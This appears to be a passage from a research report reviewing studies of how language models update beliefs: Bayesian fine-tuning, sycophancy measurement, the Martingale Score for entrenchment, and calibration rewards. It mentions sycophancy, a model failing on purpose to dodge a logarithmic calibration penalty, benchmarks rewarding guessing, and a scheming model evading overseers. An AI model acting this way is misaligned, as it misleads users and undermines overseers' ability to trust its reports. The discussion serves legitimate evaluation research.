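Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also correlated significantly with scores on four of six capability benchmarks, including difficult tests of science and mathematics. Its relationship with training data was weaker. Across copies of the Pythia models saved at successive points in training, the coefficient tended to rise, but not significantly.

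The coefficient rises so steeply with scale that it does poorly on both the independence test and the neglect test. The slope's relationship with scale is less clear. Every model updated too little, and the 10-billion-parameter Falcon model had almost the same slope as the smallest GPT-2, which has about a seventieth of the parameters. So scale seems to make updates correlate better with the evidence without reliably making them large enough. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lowest for the evidence sentences to which the models assigned the lowest probabilities, but they don't know why the models under-update.

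Part of the shortfall may come from the method. The likelihood ratio uses texts that name the author first and then describe the reader's tastes, while the posterior ratio uses the reverse order. People have reasons for the order they choose, so even a perfect predictor of human text wouldn't exactly satisfy this version of Bayes' theorem. The study also covers only base models of up to about 15 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

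### Bayesian teaching

Researchers can also train a model to update better. In an early study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small models on text the models had generated, and the models gradually became more consistent. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate a program that updates perfectly.

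Their task is to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the user wanted. The simulated user has a fixed strong preference, weak preference or no preference about each feature, and never states these preferences. There are 624 possible users. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

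The ideal program, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts with equal credence in all 624 possible users. After each choice, it applies Bayes' theorem to raise its credence in users who would have made that choice and lower it in the rest. It picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Over the same rounds, the best of eight ordinary language models, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, went from 45% to 58%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and human participants from 39% to 47%. Several of the smaller models barely beat guessing after five rounds. Asking models to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did giving them 30 rounds.

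Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of three small models. Some copies learned from conversations in which an assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted, and others from conversations with the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives accuracy after one round and after five.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
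|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Training a model to imitate the Bayesian Assistant works better than training it on correct answers, even though the assistant makes mistakes. This may be mostly because the assistant's recommendations are less noisy training data. Early in a conversation, there isn't enough evidence to work out the right answer. Suppose that 60% of the users who fit the first choice would next want flight 2, and 40% would want flight 1. The Bayesian Assistant recommends flight 2 every time, which gives the model a clear pattern to learn. The correct answer is flight 1 in four cases out of ten, with nothing in the conversation to explain why. A model trained on correct answers should learn the same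 odds given enough examples, but it had only ten conversations per user.

These results also change what we should conclude from the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. After training, a model with 9 billion parameters reached 76%, compared with 58% for a model nearly eight times its size without that training. Updating may improve with scale under ordinary training, but on this task a developer could improve it without a larger model, which is what the substitution test is meant to detect.

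How far the skill transfers is less certain. Qiu and colleagues report that models trained only on flights also got better at recommending hotels and at a web shopping task with real products, for which an exact Bayesian program would be very hard to write. This is encouraging, but all three tasks involve working out a customer's tastes from her choices, which is very different from judging how much an experiment supports a theory. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026), van Steenkiste and Linzen of Google Research give personalised recommendations as an example of where models need this skill. Companies have a commercial reason to want good recommendations, so this kind of updating doesn't look neglected.

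### Correct updates from bad beliefs

A model could learn to give the Bayesian Assistant's answers without reasoning in a similar way. To test for this, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, examined the internal activity of Qiu and colleagues' models, mostly Gemma. They fitted linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from that activity, to recover the model's credences about what the user likes. They then put those credences through the exact calculation that the Bayesian Assistant uses to choose a flight.

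The recommendations of the model trained on the Bayesian Assistant matched the Assistant's 84% of the time. An exact calculation using the credences recovered from the model matched them 86% of the time. The model therefore made nearly the best possible use of its credences, which is what it means to be as Bayesian as its beliefs allow. Its remaining disagreements with the Bayesian Assistant come mostly from somewhat wrong beliefs about the user, although the probes may also have recovered those beliefs imperfectly. The model trained on correct answers matched the Bayesian Assistant only 69% of the time, but the exact calculation from its credences reached 78%, so it had useful information about the user that it didn't act on.

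To test whether the model's beliefs caused its recommendations, the researchers altered its activity to resemble a conversation with a user who, for example, strongly liked cheap flights. They then checked whether its recommendation changed when the Bayesian Assistant's would have, and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant scored 77% on this test, and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%, close to chance. The researchers had chosen where to intervene to suit the first model, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to the second. In another test, they blocked different routes for information inside the model. The results suggested that, although its behaviour is roughly Bayesian, it gathers evidence from the whole conversation at once more than it revises a running credence after each round.

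A model can follow Bayes' theorem perfectly and still make a serious mistake if its likelihoods are wrong. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.70 that another AI system is honest, and learns that the system has passed a test that honest systems pass 95% of the time. If the model thinks schemers pass 20% of the time, Bayes' theorem raises its credence to 0.92. But if schemers actually pass 90% of the time, its credence should rise only to 0.71. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient can't detect this mistake, because it takes the likelihoods from the model.

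The Bayesian Assistant treats every choice as a sign of what the user likes. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' data, its fifth recommendation matched the user's preference 81% of the time in ordinary conversations, but 42% of the time when the researchers made three of the user's choices random. Some of this fall was unavoidable, since there was less to learn from. But in Qiu and colleagues' tests, the assistant was right 58% of the time after a single genuine choice, which suggests that the random choices misled it. A language model that learns to imitate the assistant will tend to pick up its assumptions as well as its way of updating.

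Better updating may therefore do little for safety research by itself. A model can learn good likelihoods from experience in fields with plenty of data, but nobody has a large collection of AIs known to be scheming from which to learn how often such AIs pass honesty tests.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects models' skill at drawing conclusions from evidence and, separately, at choosing which evidence to collect.

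Their game has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, without knowing when the game will end, and then names the biased button. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round. Each red result multiplies the pressed button's odds of being the biased one, relative to any other button, by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each green result divides those odds by 5. One green outweighs two reds, so a player who only counted reds could name the wrong button.

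To separate the skills, the researchers kept each player's button presses and replaced the final answer with the one that Bayes' theorem favours. The improvement measures how much the player lost by drawing bad conclusions, and the remaining gap to a nearly optimal player measures the loss from pressing the wrong buttons.

Extended reasoning mostly helped models draw conclusions. Without it, models did about equally well in short and long games, so they seem to have made little use of the extra evidence in longer games. With it, some models matched or beat humans at drawing conclusions. The gains in choosing buttons were modest, and the best quarter of human players remained clearly better at it. The best model overall, GPT-5 mini, named the right button about 61% of the time, the same as the average human.

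The test is a limited measure of updating because it records only which button the player names, so a model whose credences all moved too far could still get a perfect score. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern holds in newer ones, outside help would be more useful for choosing what to investigate, which is a large part of research, than for interpreting the results.

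Sun and colleagues tested more recent models on the tables of past cases described earlier, and also scored the sizes of the models' credences. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no consequential errors when the table had at most one feature to consider. With five features, Gemini and Claude made such errors, mainly because their credences were inaccurate rather than because they chose badly given their credences.

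Even some of those errors may have been reasonable. In the tables, the chance of the outcome depended only on how many features were present. When Sun and colleagues rescored the answers under a rule that treated each feature as distinct, the losses from bad credences shrank. The models may have learned sensibly from the tables but assumed a different rule had produced them.

### Sycophancy as updating by the wrong amount

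In Bayesian terms, a model is sycophantic when it shifts its beliefs towards a user's opinion by more than that opinion justifies as evidence. Some shift is often right, because people tend to know something about the subjects they have opinions on. A test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy therefore also penalises models for justified updates.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate the two. They ask a model for the probability of some outcome, such as how a negotiation will end or whether people in a certain country would find an action acceptable. The model sees a piece of evidence and, depending on the condition, one of three things:

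- no opinion from anyone
- a statement that a person with a common first name believes the outcome will occur
- a statement that the user believes it

They treat the model's response to the named stranger as the ordinary effect of hearing an opinion, and count any further shift in log-odds when the opinion is the user's as sycophancy. They also ask the model for its prior and likelihoods, use Bayes' theorem to calculate the posterior, and measure how far the model's stated posterior is from it. The table shows results when the model answers each question once. The third column applies the average shift to a credence of 50%, assuming natural logarithms.

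| Model | Extra shift for the user (log-odds) | A credence of 50% becomes | Error with no opinion | Change in error when the user gives an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 1.163 | 76% | 0.307 | +0.059 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.624 | 65% | 0.293 | +0.037 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.351 | 59% | 0.454 | −0.032 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 0.201 | 55% | 0.257 | +0.016 |
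| GPT-4o mini | 0.075 | 52% | 0.197 | −0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.069 | 52% | 0.269 | +0.004 |

All six models gave extra weight to the user, but the two commercial ones gave very little. This contrasts with Ren and colleagues' finding that sycophancy tends to get worse as models become more capable. Six models are too few to overturn that result, and the measures differ. GPT-4o mini, for example, moved by 0.398 when the user gave an opinion, but 0.323 of that shift also occurred when the opinion came from a stranger. The model is easily swayed by opinions in general, and on a simpler test that would have counted as sycophancy.

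Sycophancy also added little to the models' errors, which were already large. With no opinion in the prompt, their posteriors were typically 0.2 to 0.45 away from those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. Unlike the problems measured by the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, these errors don't consistently shrink as models get larger. For example, Mistral did worse than a model one-seventh its size.

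The overall changes are small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The user's opinion usually pushed a model closer to the Bayesian answer, by accident, when the model had moved too little on the evidence, but it pushed the model further away when the model had moved too far. The second result was inevitable because Atwell and colleagues selected cases where the model had overshot and then moved further in the same direction.

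A more serious problem is that their Bayesian answer uses only the original evidence and leaves out the user's opinion. Any response to that opinion therefore counts as a departure from the Bayesian answer, even one that the user's knowledge would justify. The comparison with a stranger doesn't fully solve this, since a user who took part in a negotiation probably knows more about it than a stranger.

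One of their remedies corrects a model's prior using known outcomes, then multiplies its posterior odds by the factor this applied to its prior odds. The average error falls, but the model isn't updating any better. Suppose its prior is 0.50 and its posterior is 0.60 when it should be 0.80. If the corrected prior is 0.05, the posterior should be 0.17, but the adjusted one is 0.07. The gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10, yet in both cases the model's posterior odds are three-eighths of what they should be.

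Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model with two methods. BayesSFT fine-tunes it on its own most Bayesian answers, and BayesDPO trains it to prefer the more Bayesian of two answers. Both significantly reduced its error. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120 with BayesSFT and to 0.408 with BayesDPO. But after BayesSFT, the model moved by 0.657 for a stranger's opinion, which had almost no effect before training. With five answers sampled per question, BayesSFT increased the model's total movement towards the user's opinion from 0.505 to 0.774, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.344. BayesSFT seems to have made the model treat users and strangers more alike without making it harder to sway.

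Since BayesSFT rewards the same answer whether or not the user gives an opinion, a model that learned it perfectly would ignore users' opinions. A better target would treat the user's opinion as evidence. The researchers could ask the model how likely the user would be to hold her view if it were true, and how likely if it were false. If the answers were 60% and 40%, a credence of 50% should rise to 60%. A rise to 76% would be sycophantic, and no rise at all would ignore the evidence.

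## The martingale test for entrenched beliefs

To judge how far a model should have changed its mind, a researcher has to know how strong the evidence was, and for many important questions nobody knows. A weaker test is whether someone who knew only the model's first opinion could predict which way the model will move. This test requires knowing neither the strength of the evidence nor the right answer. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, give another reason to avoid questions with known answers: they mix up a model's skill at the task with its consistency.

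### Why the next change should be unpredictable

The researcher testing a new training method had a credence of 0.70 that it worked, which was also the average of her possible later credences (0.65 × 0.86 + 0.35 × 0.40). The two are equal for any claim H and any evidence E. Multiplying P(H given E) by P(E) gives P(H and E), and the same goes for not-E. So the expected future credence is

P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

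The last step works because whenever H is true, E is either true or false. A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value.

A Bayesian may expect to change her mind, perhaps by a lot, but she can't expect to move in a particular direction on average. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that people often break this rule in politics, because they can predict from their social circles how their opinions will develop.

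### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this property to test whether language models talk themselves deeper into their first opinion, which they call belief entrenchment. Their method has four steps:

1. Give a model a yes-or-no question and have it reason in separate steps.
2. Have a second model, the judge, read the reasoning and write down a credence before the first step and after each later one. The judge was usually GPT-4o.
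3. For each change, record the credence before it (b) and the size of the change (Δb).
4. Across many questions, fit the straight line Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score.

If the earlier credences don't predict the changes, the slope differs from zero only by chance. A positive slope means high credences tend to rise compared with low ones, which is the pattern of entrenchment. A negative slope means high credences tend to fall compared with low ones, as if the model gave its earlier opinion too little weight.

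Suppose the slope is 0.10 and a credence of 0.50 does not change on average. A credence of 0.80 then becomes 0.83 after one step, and 0.20 becomes 0.17. If this continued for five steps, 0.80 would reach 0.98.

He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. Some questions were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Others were opinions posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView to invite counterarguments. For the rest, the model read a machine-learning paper's abstract and reviews and decided whether a conference should accept it. The models either reasoned alone or debated a copy of themselves. They were also given no special instruction, asked to be critical of their own opinion, or told to argue only for what they already believed.

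When models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and question type. The table averages He and colleagues' results over all models and instructions.

| Questions | Reasoning alone | Debating a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| Reddit opinions | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.057 | 0.143 |

He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. The results for forecasts and Reddit opinions fit that conclusion, but for paper acceptance the average score more than doubled with debate.

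A model told to argue only for its existing belief ought to be extremely entrenched, so if the score measured entrenchment well, this instruction should have raised it much more reliably than it did. In forecasting, the instruction raised GPT-4o's score from 0.002 to 0.090. But all three negative scores for models reasoning alone came from models given this instruction on the paper-acceptance task. Across all the set-ups, the average score was 0.070 with no special instruction, 0.066 when models were asked to be critical and 0.064 when they were told to argue only for their existing belief. (He and colleagues give a higher average for the last of these, apparently because they ignored the minus signs.)

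Where the answers were known, He and colleagues compared the size of the Martingale Score with the Brier score. In forecasting, set-ups with larger Martingale Scores were less accurate. When models reasoned alone, a Martingale Score near zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score from always answering 50%, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25.

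It makes sense that entrenchment would worsen the forecasts of models that know so little. If only half of a model's claims are true, a credence of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.26, and raising it to 0.7 worsens the score to 0.29. But He and colleagues couldn't show the same link for paper acceptance, which they attribute to noisy conference decisions. They describe the link in forecasting as causal, but they only compared set-ups, adjusting for the model, the instruction and the format, and ran no experiment that changed entrenchment alone.

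### Other causes of a positive slope

The martingale property holds under the reasoner's own probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, her credences can drift predictably even if she applies Bayes' theorem correctly. Suppose the researcher has a credence of 0.70 in each of 100 training methods, but 90 of them actually work. She will get 75 positive results instead of the 65 she expected, and her average credence will rise to 0.75. Her average credence that a method doesn't work will fall from 0.30 to 0.25. Plotting these two changes against her initial credences gives a line with a slope of 0.23, which is higher than all but one of He and colleagues' 108 scores. If only 40 of the methods worked, her average credence would fall to 0.63 and the slope would be negative.

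A positive score may therefore mean only that a model's first answers are too cautious. Known outcomes help distinguish this overcaution from entrenchment, because an overcautious forecaster becomes more accurate by moving away from 50%. In He and colleagues' forecasting tests, higher scores went with lower accuracy, so entrenchment is the better explanation there. The Reddit opinions, which had the highest scores when models reasoned alone, have no known outcomes, so they can't be checked this way.

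He and colleagues also report that reasoning moved credences slightly closer to the truth on average. However, they measured this by plain distance, which, unlike the Brier score, rewards exaggeration.

The economist Pooya Molavi has shown how general the problem is. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) asks when observed beliefs could have come from Bayes' theorem and some set of expectations about the evidence, right or wrong. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) explains that they almost always could have, provided there are finitely many possibilities and the reasoner rules none of them out. The martingale property follows only if the expectations are correct. He et al. cite Molavi for the claim that the property defines Bayesian rationality, but omit this condition.

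The judge, GPT-4o, is another possible source of error. It is told to give its own credence as an independent observer, so the score partly measures how far the reasoning persuades GPT-4o. It also sees all the steps at once, although it is supposed to ignore later steps when rating earlier ones. Suppose a model starts at 0.50 on every question, then rises to 0.70 on half of them and falls to 0.30 on the rest. If the later steps influence the judge's ratings of the starting points, it might rate them at 0.52 and 0.48 respectively. Higher credences would then seem to rise and lower ones to fall, so a perfect reasoner would look entrenched. Other judges, including two humans, mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but they did the same task and could have made the same mistake.

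In *From Drift to Coherence*, researchers had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly and computed the exact probability of each option instead of using a judge. The probabilities drifted over the early answers, which shows that models can violate the martingale property even without a judge.

Random error in the credences has the opposite effect to peeking. If the judge happens to rate the first credence too high, the next change will look too low. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show that for a perfect Bayesian the slope becomes

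−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true credences + variance of the errors)

With standard deviations of 0.1 for the errors and 0.2 for the credences, that comes to −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. Independent errors would therefore hide entrenchment, and they can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores.

A score of zero does not guarantee good reasoning either, because a model that never changes its beliefs scores zero no matter how much evidence it ignores.

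### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive a different test from the same property. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at a credence of 0.5 and zero at certainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. For a Bayesian with accurate expectations, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The researcher's experiment shows this:

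| Result | Probability | Movement | Uncertainty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.65 | 0.026 | 0.210 → 0.119 | 0.091 |
| Negative | 0.35 | 0.090 | 0.210 → 0.240 | −0.030 |
| Average | | 0.048 | | 0.048 |

For any change from p to q, the difference between movement and reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The right-hand side averages zero because the average q equals p. If movement exceeds reduction, credences tend to drift back towards 0.5, as they do when someone overreacts to evidence. If reduction exceeds movement, they tend to drift towards certainty, as they do when beliefs are entrenched.

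This test can catch a drift that the Martingale Score misses. Suppose a model's first credences all lie between 0.7 and 0.9, and reasoning raises each by 0.05. The change does not depend on the first credence, so the slope is zero. But a move from 0.80 to 0.85 has a movement of only 0.0025 and reduces uncertainty by 0.0325. The model becomes more certain without the occasional drops in credence that real evidence would cause.

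The movement test can also expose a single erratic forecaster. Suppose a model starts at 50% and then swings between 20% and 80% eight times before it learns the answer. Each swing adds 0.36 to the model's total movement, which comes to at least 2.88. In a 2019 draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69. A researcher who compared only the first and last credences would miss the swings. A calibration check can miss them too, because a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence may be perfectly calibrated even though her credences keep jumping around.

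This test also misses some errors. A change that starts at exactly 0.5 always passes, so the test would not catch a model that went from 0.5 to 0.75 on every question. A model that never changes its mind also passes, unless researchers add the outcome as a final credence of 0 or 1. The last movement is then the Brier score of the model's final forecast. For a model that always says 0.9, this score would average 0.09 if 90% of its claims came true, but 0.33 if only 60% did. Wrong priors can make this test's results misleading too, and the researcher whose methods worked more often than she expected would fail it.

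The 2019 draft includes data on 3,408 people who forecast world events. Their credences moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. This excess movement was a fairly stable trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, it had a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of the year. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, though. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) finds that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

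### What happens when new data arrive

He and colleagues gave their models no new evidence during the reasoning, so any change in belief came from the models' own arguments. Akke and colleagues studied models that did receive new evidence. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments in chemistry and protein design and saw the results before choosing again. A judge read each model's reasoning and estimated the model's credence that each option, such as a particular solvent, belonged to the best combination.

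Akke and colleagues applied both tests and corrected them for random error. For the slope, they replaced the ordinary formula with

covariance of the change with the credence one round earlier / covariance of the current credence with the credence one round earlier

If errors in different rounds are independent, the error in the earlier credence doesn't affect the later change, so it no longer biases the slope. They checked this on 300 simulated runs of a perfect Bayesian with noise added to its credences. The ordinary slope was −0.035, which would look like overreaction, while the corrected slope was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

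After the correction, both tests still indicated that the models overreacted to new data, even when the researchers hid the chemistry behind arbitrary labels such as car brands and trees. The first results changed the models' credences about three times as much as later ones did.

Models may well strengthen their existing beliefs when they reason without new data and update too much when they see new results. But the two studies used different models and kinds of question, so they don't establish that new data causes the difference. Better updating wouldn't necessarily have made the models good experimenters. Their responses stated a goal of exploring, but the models kept choosing experiments close to those they had already seen. Akke and colleagues note that a reasoner can satisfy the martingale property and still choose badly.

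### Who gains from less entrenchment

People who rely on an honest model's advice have the clearest reason to want less entrenchment. If a model's reasoning only amplifies its first guess, a long argument makes readers more confident without giving them more reason to be. The harm is probably greatest in conceptual reasoning, because no experiment will correct the mistake.

Reducing entrenchment would also help a scheming model, since one that talked itself into its first guess about whether it was in a test would make more mistakes for overseers to catch. Nobody has run a co-movement experiment to find out how much it would help. The Martingale Score measures the reasoning a model writes out, which an honest model's users depend on, but a schemer may act on credences that it never writes down. Training that improved only the written reasoning might therefore help users more than schemers,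 but training might also improve those unwritten credences.

The Martingale Score has an advantage over the Brier score in being independent of general capability, because it doesn't measure accuracy. No one has checked the score against general capability in a large set of models, but most of the models He and colleagues tested had similar levels of entrenchment. The exception was DeepSeek R1, which was significantly less entrenched. Its developer had trained it with reinforcement learning to reason at length, so companies may already be reducing entrenchment as a by-product of training models to get answers right. That would weaken the case for outside help, although the evidence comes from only one model, released in January 2025.

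The substitution argument is more promising. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model reason for longer instead of building a larger one, but only if the extra reasoning does more than restate the model's initial belief. Less entrenchment might therefore make a smaller model good enough for some safety work. Training for a low Martingale Score alone could produce a model that never updates its beliefs, so the training would also have to reward accuracy. He et al. propose using the score as a training objective and checking whether the Brier score also improves.

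## Training models to report calibrated confidence

The proposal by He and colleagues uses the Brier score to check a model after training. Ordinary training does not reward a model for stating a confidence that matches how often it is right, but developers can teach it to do so by building the score into the training reward.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

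Some hallucinations come from learning to predict text. Most people's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't read. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of this situation, that the share of such facts a base model gets wrong will be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities for pieces of text roughly match how often they occur, which is a kind of calibration. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text poorly.

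Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model that never hallucinated would score below an otherwise identical model that guessed whenever it was unsure.

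The incentive argument explains why models guess, but it explains less well why they claim to be certain. If the reward depends only on the answer, stating 95% confidence instead of 30% doesn't increase it. Training a model always to commit to an answer may make it sound more certain as a side effect, but the argument doesn't show that.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

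p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is above t. At a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because one more test for hallucination would do little against all the tests that reward guessing.

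### Rewarding the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with each answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between q and that number:

reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

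Suppose an answer is right 60% of the time. If the model states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of only 0.20. For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by setting q equal to p, which earns it p². Since p² rises with p, it should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

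That second property is easy to lose. A model can avoid any calibration penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Under RLCR this scores 0, which is less than the average score of any honest attempt with some chance of success. But if the penalty is the logarithmic score, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success scores about −0.07 on average, so the model would do better to fail on purpose. Damani and colleagues saw this in a simple game of predicting which of five options would come up next, where the model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. The same penalty didn't cause this on ordinary factual questions, so the danger depends on the task.

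Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one, both or neither of the necessary paragraphs from each training question, so that low confidence would often be justified. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error on HotpotQA, and their averages across six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

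| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that always claimed to be certain would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. The model rewarded only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA and 46% of the time on the other datasets, which matches its calibration errors. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, because a model that always claims certainty is better calibrated when it is right more often. The harm to calibration that Damani and colleagues report appeared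 on the other datasets.

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets it roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. Training on mathematics gave similar results. Compared with a reward for right answers only, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other datasets. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the improvement on HotpotQA was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.23. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method works on leading models.

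The RLCR model also writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before it states a confidence. This helps, but the reward matters more. Asking the model rewarded only for right answers to write such an analysis lowered its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was only 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis. A simpler reward, which gave half a point for "I don't know", left the error at 0.31. That reward only teaches a model to judge whether its confidence is above one half. Kalai and colleagues' thresholds might teach more if they varied from question to question.

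RLCR seems to improve probabilistic consistency too. If a model gives several different answers to a question with one right answer, its confidences in them should sum to at most 1. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, though closer to 1 than those of the model rewarded only for right answers.

### Does longer reasoning help?

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models that reason at length before answering: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models often stated a confidence above 85% when they were wrong. They looked well calibrated on two older benchmarks where they made few mistakes, but were poorly calibrated on graduate-level science and obscure facts. Gemini's accuracy and calibration error had a correlation of −1 across five benchmarks,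 as one would expect if it stated similarly high confidence on every question. Claude was the best calibrated of the four, with a correlation of −0.69.

Mei and colleagues report in their abstract that models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but their detailed results are more mixed. When they varied the amount of reasoning for Claude and o3-mini, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average. On the science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more. If a model never learned a fact, reasoning for longer can't supply it, but can produce more reasons to believe a guess. This looks a lot like the belief entrenchment that the Martingale Score is meant to detect.

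They also tried having a model review its own reasoning in a new session. In one case, a model had answered with 75% confidence that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961 (the correct year is 1969). When told to look for flaws in its reasoning, it pointed out that it had relied on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%. Such reviews improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude. A neutral request to reconsider, with no mention of flaws, slightly increased the average calibration error.

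These models came out between December 2024 and February 2025, but many commercial models were still overconfident in early 2026.

### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated on average while being overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others. Multicalibration requires the model to be calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. Someone who asks a medical question cares whether the medical answers the model gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and calibration averaged over every subject doesn't guarantee this.

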